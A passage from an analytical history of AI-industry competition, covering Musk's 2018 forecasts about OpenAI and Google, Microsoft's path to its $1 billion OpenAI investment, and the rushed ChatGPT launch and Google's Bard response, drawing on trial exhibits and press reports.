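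Karpathy's own analysis that night was about money. DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and he guessed that it was now spending about half a billion a year. Google's parent company had made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016, so it could easily afford this. OpenAI's tax returns, also trial exhibits, show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017. DeepMind spent roughly 19 times OpenAI's revenue in 2016, and Google had other AI teams.

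He also argued that scale mattered most. He thought the main algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that anyone could copy a new one from a paper, so computing power would be necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. He expected Tesla to have a working self-driving system in two or three years and thought the extra sales could pay for AI research. He couldn't see anything else that might provide money on Google's scale within a decade. Musk sent this to Sutskever and Brockman, called it "exactly right", and added that even Tesla had only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google.

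Musk left OpenAI's board three weeks later. According to OpenAI's December 2024 timeline, he told the staff that they should follow their own path to raising billions a year and that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla.

### "0%"

In November 2018 Gabe Newell of Valve asked Musk about a SpaceX tour for the game designer Hideo Kojima. Musk also wrote in his reply that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "could muster the resources to serve as an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" (reproduced in *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up*, 2026). He said he was trying to provide one through Tesla, which had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

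This is probably the best evidence that Musk meant what he said. In January he had been bargaining with OpenAI's leaders, but he had little to gain from Newell, except perhaps Newell's interest in Tesla's project. He also gave the same reason as before, OpenAI's lack of resources.

On 17 December Altman sent Musk one of his regular updates. He wrote that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to have "a good dialogue bot" the next year. He was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft, and OpenAI had enough money for about two years. Nine days later, in the email with the 0%, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

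Altman asked for a meeting to discuss increasing the percentage. He thought OpenAI had a good plan for getting the capital but was carrying it out too slowly. Musk answered that OpenAI would "only get further behind" and that he was surprised Altman couldn't see it. He then told Altman to always overestimate competitors, and complained that Altman was doing the opposite.

Altman's view soon moved closer to Musk's, at least in what he told Musk. In October 2020, Altman defended the Microsoft deal by telling him that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions. Musk had used almost the same phrase about Tesla and Google in 2018.

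### What Google and OpenAI had built

| By the end of | Google and DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Transformer, AlphaGo, AlphaZero, BERT, first AlphaFold | One-on-one Dota 2 player, GPT |
| 2020 | T5, AlphaFold 2 | Dota 2 team that beat the world champions, GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| 2022 | LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM | Codex, DALL-E 2, ChatGPT |

When Musk wrote his 0% email in December 2018, almost all the public evidence put Google ahead of OpenAI in research, including research on language. OpenAI had released the first GPT, a language model built on Google's transformer, in June. Four months later Google released BERT, which scored 80.5 on GLUE, a standard set of tests of language understanding, against 72.8 for GPT. In December DeepMind's AlphaFold won an international contest in predicting the shapes of proteins.

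But BERT was made for analysing text, whereas GPT could also write it, and OpenAI kept making its models bigger. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, seven weeks after Musk's email, and wrote far more convincing prose than earlier systems. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as T5, Google's largest published language model of the same general type. That October, Altman called GPT-3 the most powerful language model in existence, which was probably true among publicly known models.

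Google was still ahead in other fields. A month after Altman's message, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures so accurately that many biologists considered a 50-year-old problem largely solved. Google also caught up in language. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla beat GPT-3 on most tests with fewer than half as many parameters, and Google also built PaLM, which had 540 billion. Just before ChatGPT's release, Google's language models were probably about as good as OpenAI's, and Google had much more computing power. OpenAI was a serious competitor by 2020, but it hadn't overtaken Google in AI as a whole.

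### Which parts of Musk's forecast were wrong

Musk's 0% forecast applied only if OpenAI didn't change dramatically, and within seven months it had a new legal structure and $1 billion from Microsoft, so the forecast can't be scored. Altman's similar statement from 2020 can't be scored either.

Musk was wrong that OpenAI would only fall further behind Google. GPT-2 put OpenAI at the front in text generation before it had received any of Microsoft's $1 billion investment, though Musk might have replied that one good language model didn't make OpenAI a counterweight to Google.

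Musk was also wrong that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, an average of less than $1 billion a year between his email and ChatGPT's release. Outside estimates put the cost of computing for GPT-3's final training run at roughly $5 million to $12 million. Salaries and failed experiments cost much more than that, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's machines, but several hundred million dollars would probably still have been enough to produce a leading language model in 2020. Anthropic built its first Claude model in 2022, after raising about $700 million in total.

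Several hundred million dollars wouldn't have kept either company competitive for long, and both later raised many billions. Brockman had told Musk in 2017 that OpenAI would eventually need $10 billion, so they agreed about the scale but not the timing. Brockman's figure of $150 million for 2018 looks like the better estimate.

The claim that only Tesla could compete was the clearest mistake. Microsoft supplied the money within 18 months, although Karpathy had thought no other source likely within a decade. Tesla's market value passed $1 trillion in 2021, enough to pay for a large AI lab. But it didn't have a fully self-driving car by then, and Musk sET up a direct competitor to OpenAI as a separate company in 2023. In March 2026, however, he posted that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI".

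Karpathy described the size of Google's budget reasonably well, but he and Musk wrongly assumed that a lead in resources would automatically become a lead in capability. Although Google had invented the transformer and had far more chips, OpenAI was quicker to bet on training ever larger models to write text.

### What the fear changed

Fear of Google clearly helped lead to OpenAI's founding. Before OpenAI existed, Altman gave this fear as a reason to start it in a private message to Musk, whom he wanted to fund it. But he was right that Google was ahead, so OpenAI wasn't founded because of a misjudgment of Google's position. The founders may have been wrong about how soon anyone would build AGI. If they had expected it later, the project would have seemed less urgent but probably still worthwhile, because they objected to Google controlling AGI at all. According to Internal Tech Emails,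 Altman texted Musk in February 2023 that he thought OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI".

OpenAI planned a for-profit arm for several reasons. Computing was getting more expensive, and OpenAI was losing staff over pay. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's ambitions in AI as "another reason to change course". That September, Sutskever and Brockman admitted they had let "the idea of financial return" influence their decisions. Competition from Google made the need for money more urgent, but a lab that wanted to train very large models would have needed outside investors even if Google had been much weaker.

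Fear of Google does not easily explain why Musk withheld donations from OpenAI. He stopped giving during the struggle over control, at about the time of OpenAI's greatest success up to then, and before he declared that it was bound to fail. Cutting off money to Google's challenger would also have been a strange response if fear of Google had been his main motive.

His departure had more than one cause. OpenAI agreed in its March 2024 account that he had said there needed to be a relevant competitor to Google and that he would build it himself. A more accurate view of OpenAI's prospects might have persuaded him to stay, but he would quite possibly have left anyway. He had failed to get control, the others had privately considered removing him, and in November 2017 they already expected him to start a competing project at Tesla.

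If Musk's pessimism contributed to his departure, it may have helped to prove him wrong. OpenAI says its leaders thought in November 2017 that his leaving would make it easier to find a structure for raising capital, because his need for absolute control had caused an impasse. In March 2018, a month after he left, Altman was discussing a new type of investment with four or five large companies. It would let them earn up to 50 times what they put in.

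OpenAI announced the finished version, the capped-profit company OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Anything above that would belong to the original nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company. Only a minority of the board could own financial stakes, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In an early term sheet, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

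Altman had sent Musk that term sheet four months before the 0% email, so the email can't have caused this. In its draft announcement, OpenAI said that spending on computing was growing exponentially across the field and that it hadn't been able to raise enough as a nonprofit. The draft doesn't mention Google by name. An accurate view of Google would probably have led to much the same decision. The structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit owning about 26% and Microsoft 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

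OpenAI's leaders promised to put safety first despite their fear of Google. In his reply to the "certain failure" email, Brockman wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In 2018 Google was the company most likely to build AGI first, but seven months before the Charter, OpenAI's leaders had written that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. They would probably have found it hard to accept DeepMind as a project that deserved their help.

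## Microsoft's reversal on OpenAI, 2017 to 2019

In January 2018, Microsoft's executives were reluctant to give OpenAI another $35 million to $50 million in computing credits. Eighteen months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. By then its leaders thought more highly of both OpenAI and Google, but OpenAI had also changed what it was offering.

Microsoft first noticed OpenAI as a customer that Amazon had won. On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. "AWS seems to have sneaked in there," he wrote, referring to Amazon Web Services, the larger rival of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from *Musk v. Altman* and found that Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million worth of computing for $10 million. Microsoft won the account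 in 2016 by offering $60 million worth for the same price. An internal slide deck listed the expected benefits as a "halo effect" for Azure and a chance to attract developers and start-ups, so Microsoft was treating the discount largely as advertising.

### The request Microsoft turned down

As advertising, the deal soon looked expensive. OpenAI paid $0.24 an hour for a GPU that Azure listed at $1.15, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million over three years, but OpenAI was on course to use up its allowance in half that time.

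After the Dota 2 win of August 2017, Altman requested $300 million worth of computing to train a team of five bots. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, replied that the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million in extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently another way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. His team calculated that Microsoft would lose about $150 million on the deal, which he called "a non-starter".

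Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox games division in return for more support for the Dota research. Xbox liked the idea but wouldn't pay for the $35 million to $50 million in credits, so Nadella asked his senior colleagues what they thought.

He told them he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it could help Microsoft get ahead. But he thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or partners. Scott was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough either. Eric Horvitz, another senior scientist, suspected the Dota project was meant to show how AI could "crush humans", in line with Musk's warnings. Microsoft's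 marketing staff already believed Nadella didn't want to promote machines beating people.

The main argument for paying was that OpenAI might otherwise move to Amazon. Scott worried that it would leave "in a huff" and criticize Azure on the way out. He thought OpenAI was recruiting well and would become influential, but he wasn't sure that its goodwill was worth the price. Zander feared that OpenAI would leave and then share a major invention with a competitor. He thought Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would produce nothing uniquely valuable. Scott listed some developments that might change his mind, but he considered none of them likely.

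Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google, according to GeekWire. The executives had been worrying about a different competitor. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, however, quotes Musk's lawyers, who wrote that Musk phoned Nadella in 2017 to ask for more discounted computing and that Nadella agreed. Both accounts could be true if Nadella agreed to some help before the August match and Microsoft refused the much bigger project that followed.

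### What a video game could show

OpenAI trained its Dota software by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards through trial and error. The five-player version played 180 years of games against itself every day, using 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. It won two of three exhibition games against a human team in August 2018, lost to two professional teams later that month, and beat the world champions in April 2019.

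Few useful jobs allow that much practice. A game can run faster than real time, every match has a score, and losing does no harm. Skill at Dota also doesn't help a program with tasks such as answering email. The Dota result was therefore weak evidence that AGI was close, though some people at OpenAI took it more seriously. In April 2018 Zilis told Musk that the software's sharp improvement was apparently making people there worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Scott and Shum were right to doubt that AGI was near, since no lab was close to it in 2018.

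The Dota project was good evidence that OpenAI could run very large training jobs, a skill that also matters for language models. Microsoft could see some of this evidence in its own billing records, but its executives treated OpenAI's demand for computing mainly as a cost.

They also underestimated how valuable OpenAI could become. Microsoft's stake was worth just over $200 billion in May 2026, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*. That figure makes the 2018 decision look worse than it was. Much of the value came from work that Microsoft later paid for, and nobody was offering Microsoft shares in January 2018. The proposal was for a partnership on game-playing AI, and OpenAI didn't release its first GPT model until that June. Executives could reasonably have rejected the proposal while taking OpenAI seriously. Nadella's remark that OpenAI was ahead of Microsoft's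 own teams was the most perceptive in the thread, but he didn't act on it then.

### What Scott compared in 2019

In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (12 June 2019), Scott told Nadella and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He may also have meant OpenAI's Dota project, which had failed to impress him 17 months earlier, though Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* takes the remark as a reference to AlphaGo. Scott now called his attitude a mistake, because the labs had reused the infrastructure behind their game-playing systems to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate.

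Scott used BERT, a model Google had published in October 2018, for comparison. Microsoft knew the design but took about six months to train the larger version, with 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Scott estimated that Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so Google had a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones before Microsoft caught up.

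He could see some of the results. Google had just gained 10 percentage points on one of the measures Microsoft used to compare search engines' answers to questions, a gain he attributed to models like BERT. Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were "getting scarily good". Microsoft had clever machine-learning researchers, but its core deep learning teams were very small and had been held back. He thought that even with more money, they would need time to learn to work at a larger scale.

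This was much better evidence than a Dota match. Microsoft had tried to build the same model as Google from a published design, so the delay measured how well its machines and staff could build it. The search and email comparisons also concerned products that both companies sold. Scott was admitting his own error to his superiors, which makes the email more believable, although he was also arguing for a deal. The weakest part is the claim about Google's head start, because only Google knew how long it had been using BERT before publication.

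### Was Microsoft "multiple years behind"?

Scott was right that Microsoft was behind, but the size of the gap varied by technology. His own figures for BERT imply a lag of about a year. The lag in specialized chips was much longer. Google began using AI chips of its own design in its data centres in 2015, and Microsoft didn't announce its equivalent, Maia, until November 2023.

Microsoft caught up faster in training individual models. In February 2020, eight months after the email, it announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, compared with 11 billion for Google's T5. Parameter counts don't prove that Turing-NLG was better, and Google may have had larger models in private. Still, a company that was several years behind in every respect probably couldn't have done this. Scott may have overestimated Google's lead in training, or his warning may have helped Microsoft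 close the gap. Nadella wanted it to, and he replied to the email that he would make sure Microsoft's infrastructure staff delivered.

Google's infrastructure did improve its products. In October 2019 it announced that it was using BERT in its search engine and expected this to affect one in ten English-language searches in the United States. But Google already had about 90% of the search market, so better answers could do little to increase its share.

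Google's own staff were also cautious about relying on such models. In an internal email released by the US Department of Justice (2023), one employee called BERT a "wake-up call" but thought deep learning was at least a couple of years from taking over search ranking. The employee argued that switching everything to it at once could sacrifice the gains still available from older methods.

Google was slower to build new products around language models. In 2021, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub introduced Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year. Google did lead in infrastructure in 2019, but that lead improved its existing products and did not put it ahead in the new ones that followed.

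### The first billion

Nadella endorsed Scott's email the same day in a reply he copied to Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood. The companies announced the $1 billion investment on 22 July.

OpenAI needed the money for computing, as it had told other investors. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product to cover its costs would have changed its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead. Microsoft (2019) said it would become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling that technology, and that the two would build supercomputers together. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got an option to invest a second billion. Because Microsoft had put in 85% of the investors' money, it could veto major decisions, such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure.

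Gates opposed the deal and, according to Nadella's deposition, wanted Microsoft "to just do our own". Microsoft knew it was behind Google, but it still had to decide whether to buy help or build its own models. Nadella said that he and Scott had chosen OpenAI because its work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than the alternatives. GPT-3 supported that judgment within a year. Microsoft's own model, Turing-NLG, suggests that Gates's plan was also feasible, but GPT-3 came out only three months later with ten times as many parameters.

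The choice was hard to reverse. Nadella called it a "one-way door" at the trial, GeekWire reports, because Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself. Microsoft's own researchers couldn't use the computing that went to OpenAI.

Another $10 billion in 2023 brought Microsoft's total investment to about $13 billion. While preparing for that investment, Nadella described a new worry in an April 2022 email. He didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* uses this email to explain the whole $13 billion, but the email is poor evidence of his motives in 2019, nearly three years earlier.

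A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. Most of the gain so far is on paper. Quartz (2026) reports testimony that Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, less than it had invested.

### Google or Amazon

Microsoft had commercial reasons to invest that didn't depend on Google's lead. On the day of the announcement, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* (Bass, 2019) described Microsoft as gaining a prominent cloud customer. Eight days earlier, Hood had told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from OpenAI's spending on Azure than from its capped share of OpenAI's profits. The exclusive contract also kept OpenAI's business away from Amazon.

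But fear of Amazon can't easily explain the size of the investment. Microsoft's executives discussed that danger at length in January 2018 and still wouldn't pay $50 million to avoid it. By 2019 OpenAI was using Google's computers, so keeping it from Amazon was less urgent, though winning it back would still have helped Azure. Microsoft's wish to have OpenAI as a customer probably influenced the terms of the contract more than the decision to spend $1 billion.

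Scott's email supports the Google explanation more strongly, because Nadella cited the email to Hood as his reason for the deal. The email isn't conclusive, since its blacked-out parts could contain other reasons for investing.

This evidence suggests that Microsoft invested in OpenAI after its executives realized they had underestimated it and Scott realized he had underestimated what Google's game-playing research could lead to. Even if "multiple years" overstated the lag, a smaller estimate would probably have led to the same deal, because a one-year lag would have been worrying enough and Nadella liked OpenAI's approach.

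OpenAI's offer had also improved. In January 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit asking for a discount on video-game research. By July 2019 it had produced GPT-2, and its new capped-profit company could sell Microsoft a stake and license its technology. Better judgment in 2018 might therefore have brought the deal forward by only a year or so. Scott knew by March 2018 that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm, but when he emailed Nadella about it, he asked whether OpenAI's donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had paid for open research so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

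## The release of ChatGPT and Google's response, 2022 to 2023

By the summer of 2022, at least three companies had a model that could hold a convincing conversation. Google had shown its model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and by August 2022 people on a waiting list could try it in a few restricted demonstrations. Two of LaMDA's main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had already left, reportedly because Google wouldn't release a chatbot. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened a chatbot to the public that September.

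Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety*. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished it that summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic had roughly 50 employees at the time.

OpenAI had two candidate models for a chatbot. It finished training GPT-3.5, an improved GPT-3, in early 2022 and sold developers access to versions of it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, it finished training the much stronger GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing and adjusting it.

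On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 70%, Google's PaLM 69% and GPT-4 86%. So in late 2022 Google was level with OpenAI's publicly available models but well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

### A rumour about Anthropic

In mid-November 2022 an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. Some were confused, because they had been working all year towards GPT-4, which OpenAI planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. This chatbot would use GPT-3.5 instead. OpenAI released it as ChatGPT on 30 November.

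On 3 February 2023, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published the earliest detailed account of why OpenAI released ChatGPT, in a column that Picciano (2023) reprints in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Anonymous sources told him that some OpenAI executives feared other companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. The executives also thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. Roose didn't say which companies they feared.

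Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel named Anthropic in an *Atlantic* article that November, after interviewing ten current and former OpenAI employees. Hao repeated the account in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, and added that Anthropic hadn't been planning to release anything soon. A Reuters article of June 2026, published in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, gives the most detail. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, until rumours of Anthropic's project reached Altman in mid-November 2022. One of them described a sudden push to "ship this in two weeks".

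These accounts agree well, but all their sources are anonymous, and some of the same people may have talked to all the reporters. No published message from November 2022 shows Altman or another executive discussing Claude. A similar message from Musk or Scott would have settled the matter.

OpenAI's leaders gave a different explanation on the record. In a February 2023 *Forbes* article quoted by Willison (2025), Brockman said of ChatGPT that "None of us were that enamored by it". According to *Forbes*, Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November because those tools hadn't caught on inside the company and because image generators such as Stable Diffusion had suddenly made AI popular.

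Both explanations could be true. The *Forbes* version explains why OpenAI went back to the chatbot, but not why it had to be ready in two weeks. Executives also had a reason to leave Anthropic out, since few companies like to admit they were frightened by a much smaller one founded by their own former staff.

Because of the hurry, many people at OpenAI didn't know about the launch. They included employees in safety roles, according to the *Atlantic* passage in Willison (2023). Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 that the board had learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Zilis, also on the board, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief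 says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she wasn't a neutral witness, but Toner had no such ties.

### The release that wasn't coming

In March 2023, when Anthropic began offering Claude to customers, it said it had chosen to use the first version for safety research instead of releasing it. It was now willing to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

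Amodei has since emphasized competition more. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, he said Anthropic had delayed Claude by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure how safe the model was and partly to avoid "kick[ing] off a race". In a 2026 podcast, as summarized by NDTV, he mentioned only the fear that an arms race would leave too little time to build the systems safely.

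All of these statements came after ChatGPT, and they make Anthropic look good. A company of 50 people might also have struggled to run a popular chatbot. But Anthropic kept a very valuable product to itself for months, and Amodei admits that it probably gave up the lead among consumers by doing so. There is no public evidence that it was preparing a public launch in November 2022.

If both companies' accounts are right, OpenAI judged Anthropic's technology correctly but rushed out ChatGPT to beat a release that Anthropic wasn't planning. Fudenberg and Koh model almost exactly this kind of mistake, in a race between firms that doubt each other's willingness to stop.

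OpenAI did have some reason for its suspicion. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had invested $500 million in Anthropic, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, days before OpenAI's decision. Anthropic kept the money but couldn't expect more from FTX, and a start-up that needs new investors has good reason to show them a product. One commenter in a forum discussion of *Anthropic core views on AI safety* recalled that Claude's first limited release came roughly two months after the bankruptcy. Anthropic might well have released Claude in 2023 even if ChatGPT hadn't existed.

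The rumour probably brought ChatGPT's release forward by about three and a half months. The case doesn't strictly meet the first condition for causation, because no document from before the launch records the mistaken belief. It meets the second, because the anonymous accounts give the rumour as Altman's reason, and probably the third. On the fourth, the evidence of what OpenAI would have done otherwise is unusually good, because the company already planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4.

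OpenAI also genuinely wanted feedback. It used data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to make fewer things up, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on one internal test of factual accuracy. But OpenAI could have collected such feedback at any time that year and hadn't hurried to do so before November.

Amodei said of Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back that "probably the world gained a few months". That is about right if releasing Claude in September 2022 would have started the boom, which instead began at the end of November. But if OpenAI had never heard about Claude, the boom might not have started until March 2023. By this estimate, holding Claude back delayed the race by about three months, and the rumour that Claude existed sped it up by slightly more.

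Anthropic could perhaps have avoided this by announcing its decision at the time. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Toner and others, discusses costly signals, which CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published the paper, defines as statements or actions whose sender will lose something by backing down. The paper praises Anthropic for delaying Claude and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur" (quoted in Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*). The delay was certainly costly, but it failed as a signal to OpenAI because the rumour about the chatbot spread, apparently without the news that Anthropic had decided to hold it back. A public promise might also have failed, since OpenAI would have had to trust people who had left because they didn't trust its leaders.

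Altman told Toner the paper could cause problems for OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating, and later told his executives that he had reprimanded her. A month after the paper came out, Toner and three other directors voted to fire him, but he was back within days.

### What Google misjudged

OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be popular. Employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. By Roose's figures, it had a million users within five days and more than 30 million after two months. A better-known estimate put the two-month figure at 100 million, but Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thinks 30 million is much more reliable because it came from people with access to the data.

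At a Google staff meeting that December, one of the most popular questions was whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity", given that Google had had LaMDA for a while. CNBC's report, reprinted by Newsio (2022), says Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar capabilities but more to lose from mistakes, because people had to be able to trust its answers. Dean said Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. But he conceded that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have", 9to5Google (2022) reports.

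Pichai and Dean were roughly right about the technology behind ChatGPT, as the MMLU scores show. They were less right about OpenAI itself, which had finished training GPT-4 four months earlier. They also didn't address the difference between a good language model and a good chatbot. OpenAI had put a lot of effort into training its models with people's ratings of the models' answers, and when Google released a chatbot, most reviewers thought it was worse than ChatGPT.

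Google's larger mistake was to assume that people would judge a chatbot harshly for making things up. The evidence available in 2022 supported this assumption. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped that summer, and in November Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism for its false answers. Some of OpenAI's own staff expected ChatGPT to fail for the same reasons. But millions of people liked a chatbot that was often wrong, at least from a company they had barely heard of.

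Google had less excuse for underestimating OpenAI's willingness to risk its reputation by releasing a chatbot. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, and in 2022 it had released DALL-E 2, an image generator that people could easily have misused. Anyone at Google who expected OpenAI to keep a working chatbot private hadn't looked closely at its earlier releases.

Even with a better forecast, Google might not have released a chatbot before OpenAI. Each chatbot answer cost more to produce than a page of search results and left less room for advertisements. Advertising was Google's main source of income, while OpenAI had no advertising business to protect.

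### Code red and Bard

Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Pichai moved teams onto AI products, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back to review the plans. In January the newspaper described a presentation that listed more than 20 products to unveil that year. According to the presentation, Google would "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in releasing AI and find a faster way to get products through its ethical reviews.

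On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced a chatbot called Bard, based on a small version of LaMDA. The next day Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. In an advertisement for Bard, someone asked what they could tell a nine-year-old about the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope. Part of Bard's answer was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. This was wrong, because a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004.

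Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 7.7% of its market value that day, or about $100 billion. Investors were probably reacting to the risk that Google would lose the search market, since an error about astronomy can't explain a loss that large. They had seen Microsoft's presentation the day before, and Google's event in Paris that morning offered little to match it. Bing had also made errors in Microsoft's presentation, including misstated figures from a clothing company's accounts, but few people noticed until the following week.

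Investors overestimated both Microsoft and OpenAI. Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. But over the next two years Bing's share of the world's searches rose only from about 3% to about 4%, while Google's annual search revenue grew from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. Alphabet's shares recovered their loss within three months.

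Google's employees were more worried about Bard itself. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that staff who tested it before its release had called it "a pathological liar". One said its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving could get people seriously hurt. In February, an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people saw. According to Bloomberg, the company's head of AI governance overruled a risk assessment in which her team had said Bard wasn't ready.

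Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March and described it as an experiment. ChatGPT clearly influenced the date. The leaked memos and the presentation date from before the launch and give ChatGPT as a reason for it. They are stronger evidence than AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, which says only that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later if OpenAI hadn't gone first.

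The timing of Bard's release does not meet the third condition, however. By early 2023 Google's managers correctly believed that OpenAI had a very popular product and was going to put its technology into Bing. They may have exaggerated the danger to the search business, but Google would still have wanted a chatbot soon if they had judged that danger accurately. If a misjudgment affected Bard, it was Google's earlier failure to expect that people would want chatbots. Had Google expected this, it could have spent 2022 preparing LaMDA for the public, and its testers might have had fewer complaints.

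GPT-4 came out on 14 March, a week before Bard and on the same day as Claude. OpenAI had planned to release it in early 2023 since before ChatGPT existed, so neither Bard nor Claude seems to have hurried it. To find out whether the launch would make competitors hurry, OpenAI had asked forecasters with good records how its timing and publicity would affect what the company called acceleration risk, which included competition leading companies to lower their safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

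OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly for this reason, and it didn't wait another six. It also doubted that a quiet launch would help much, because it had learned from "recent deployments" that quiet launches may not work when people can easily try a new ability. It was very likely referring to ChatGPT, which Altman had introduced in a short series of posts as "an early demo".

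BuzzFeed News quoted an AI adviser that week who thought only the first one or two companies on the market would gain an advantage, a highly decisive race in the terms of the race models. He was largely right about consumers, because ChatGPT was still the most popular chatbot three years later. But Anthropic, which had given up its chance to be first, caught up by selling mainly to businesses. This took about three years, according to Reuters.

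### "Nothing revolutionary"

Several of OpenAI's competitors thought the public was overreacting. In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its techniques. He considered it well put together but "nothing revolutionary", and said Google, Meta and about half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology. He thought Google and Meta hadn't released anything like it because they had more to lose from a system that made things up.

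LeCun was right that the main techniques behind ChatGPT were not new. Google had invented the transformer, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the main idea behind training on human ratings in 2017. He was also right that other companies could build something similar, as Anthropic and Google showed when they released Claude and Bard two months later. His explanation of Google's caution matched what Pichai and Dean had told their staff.

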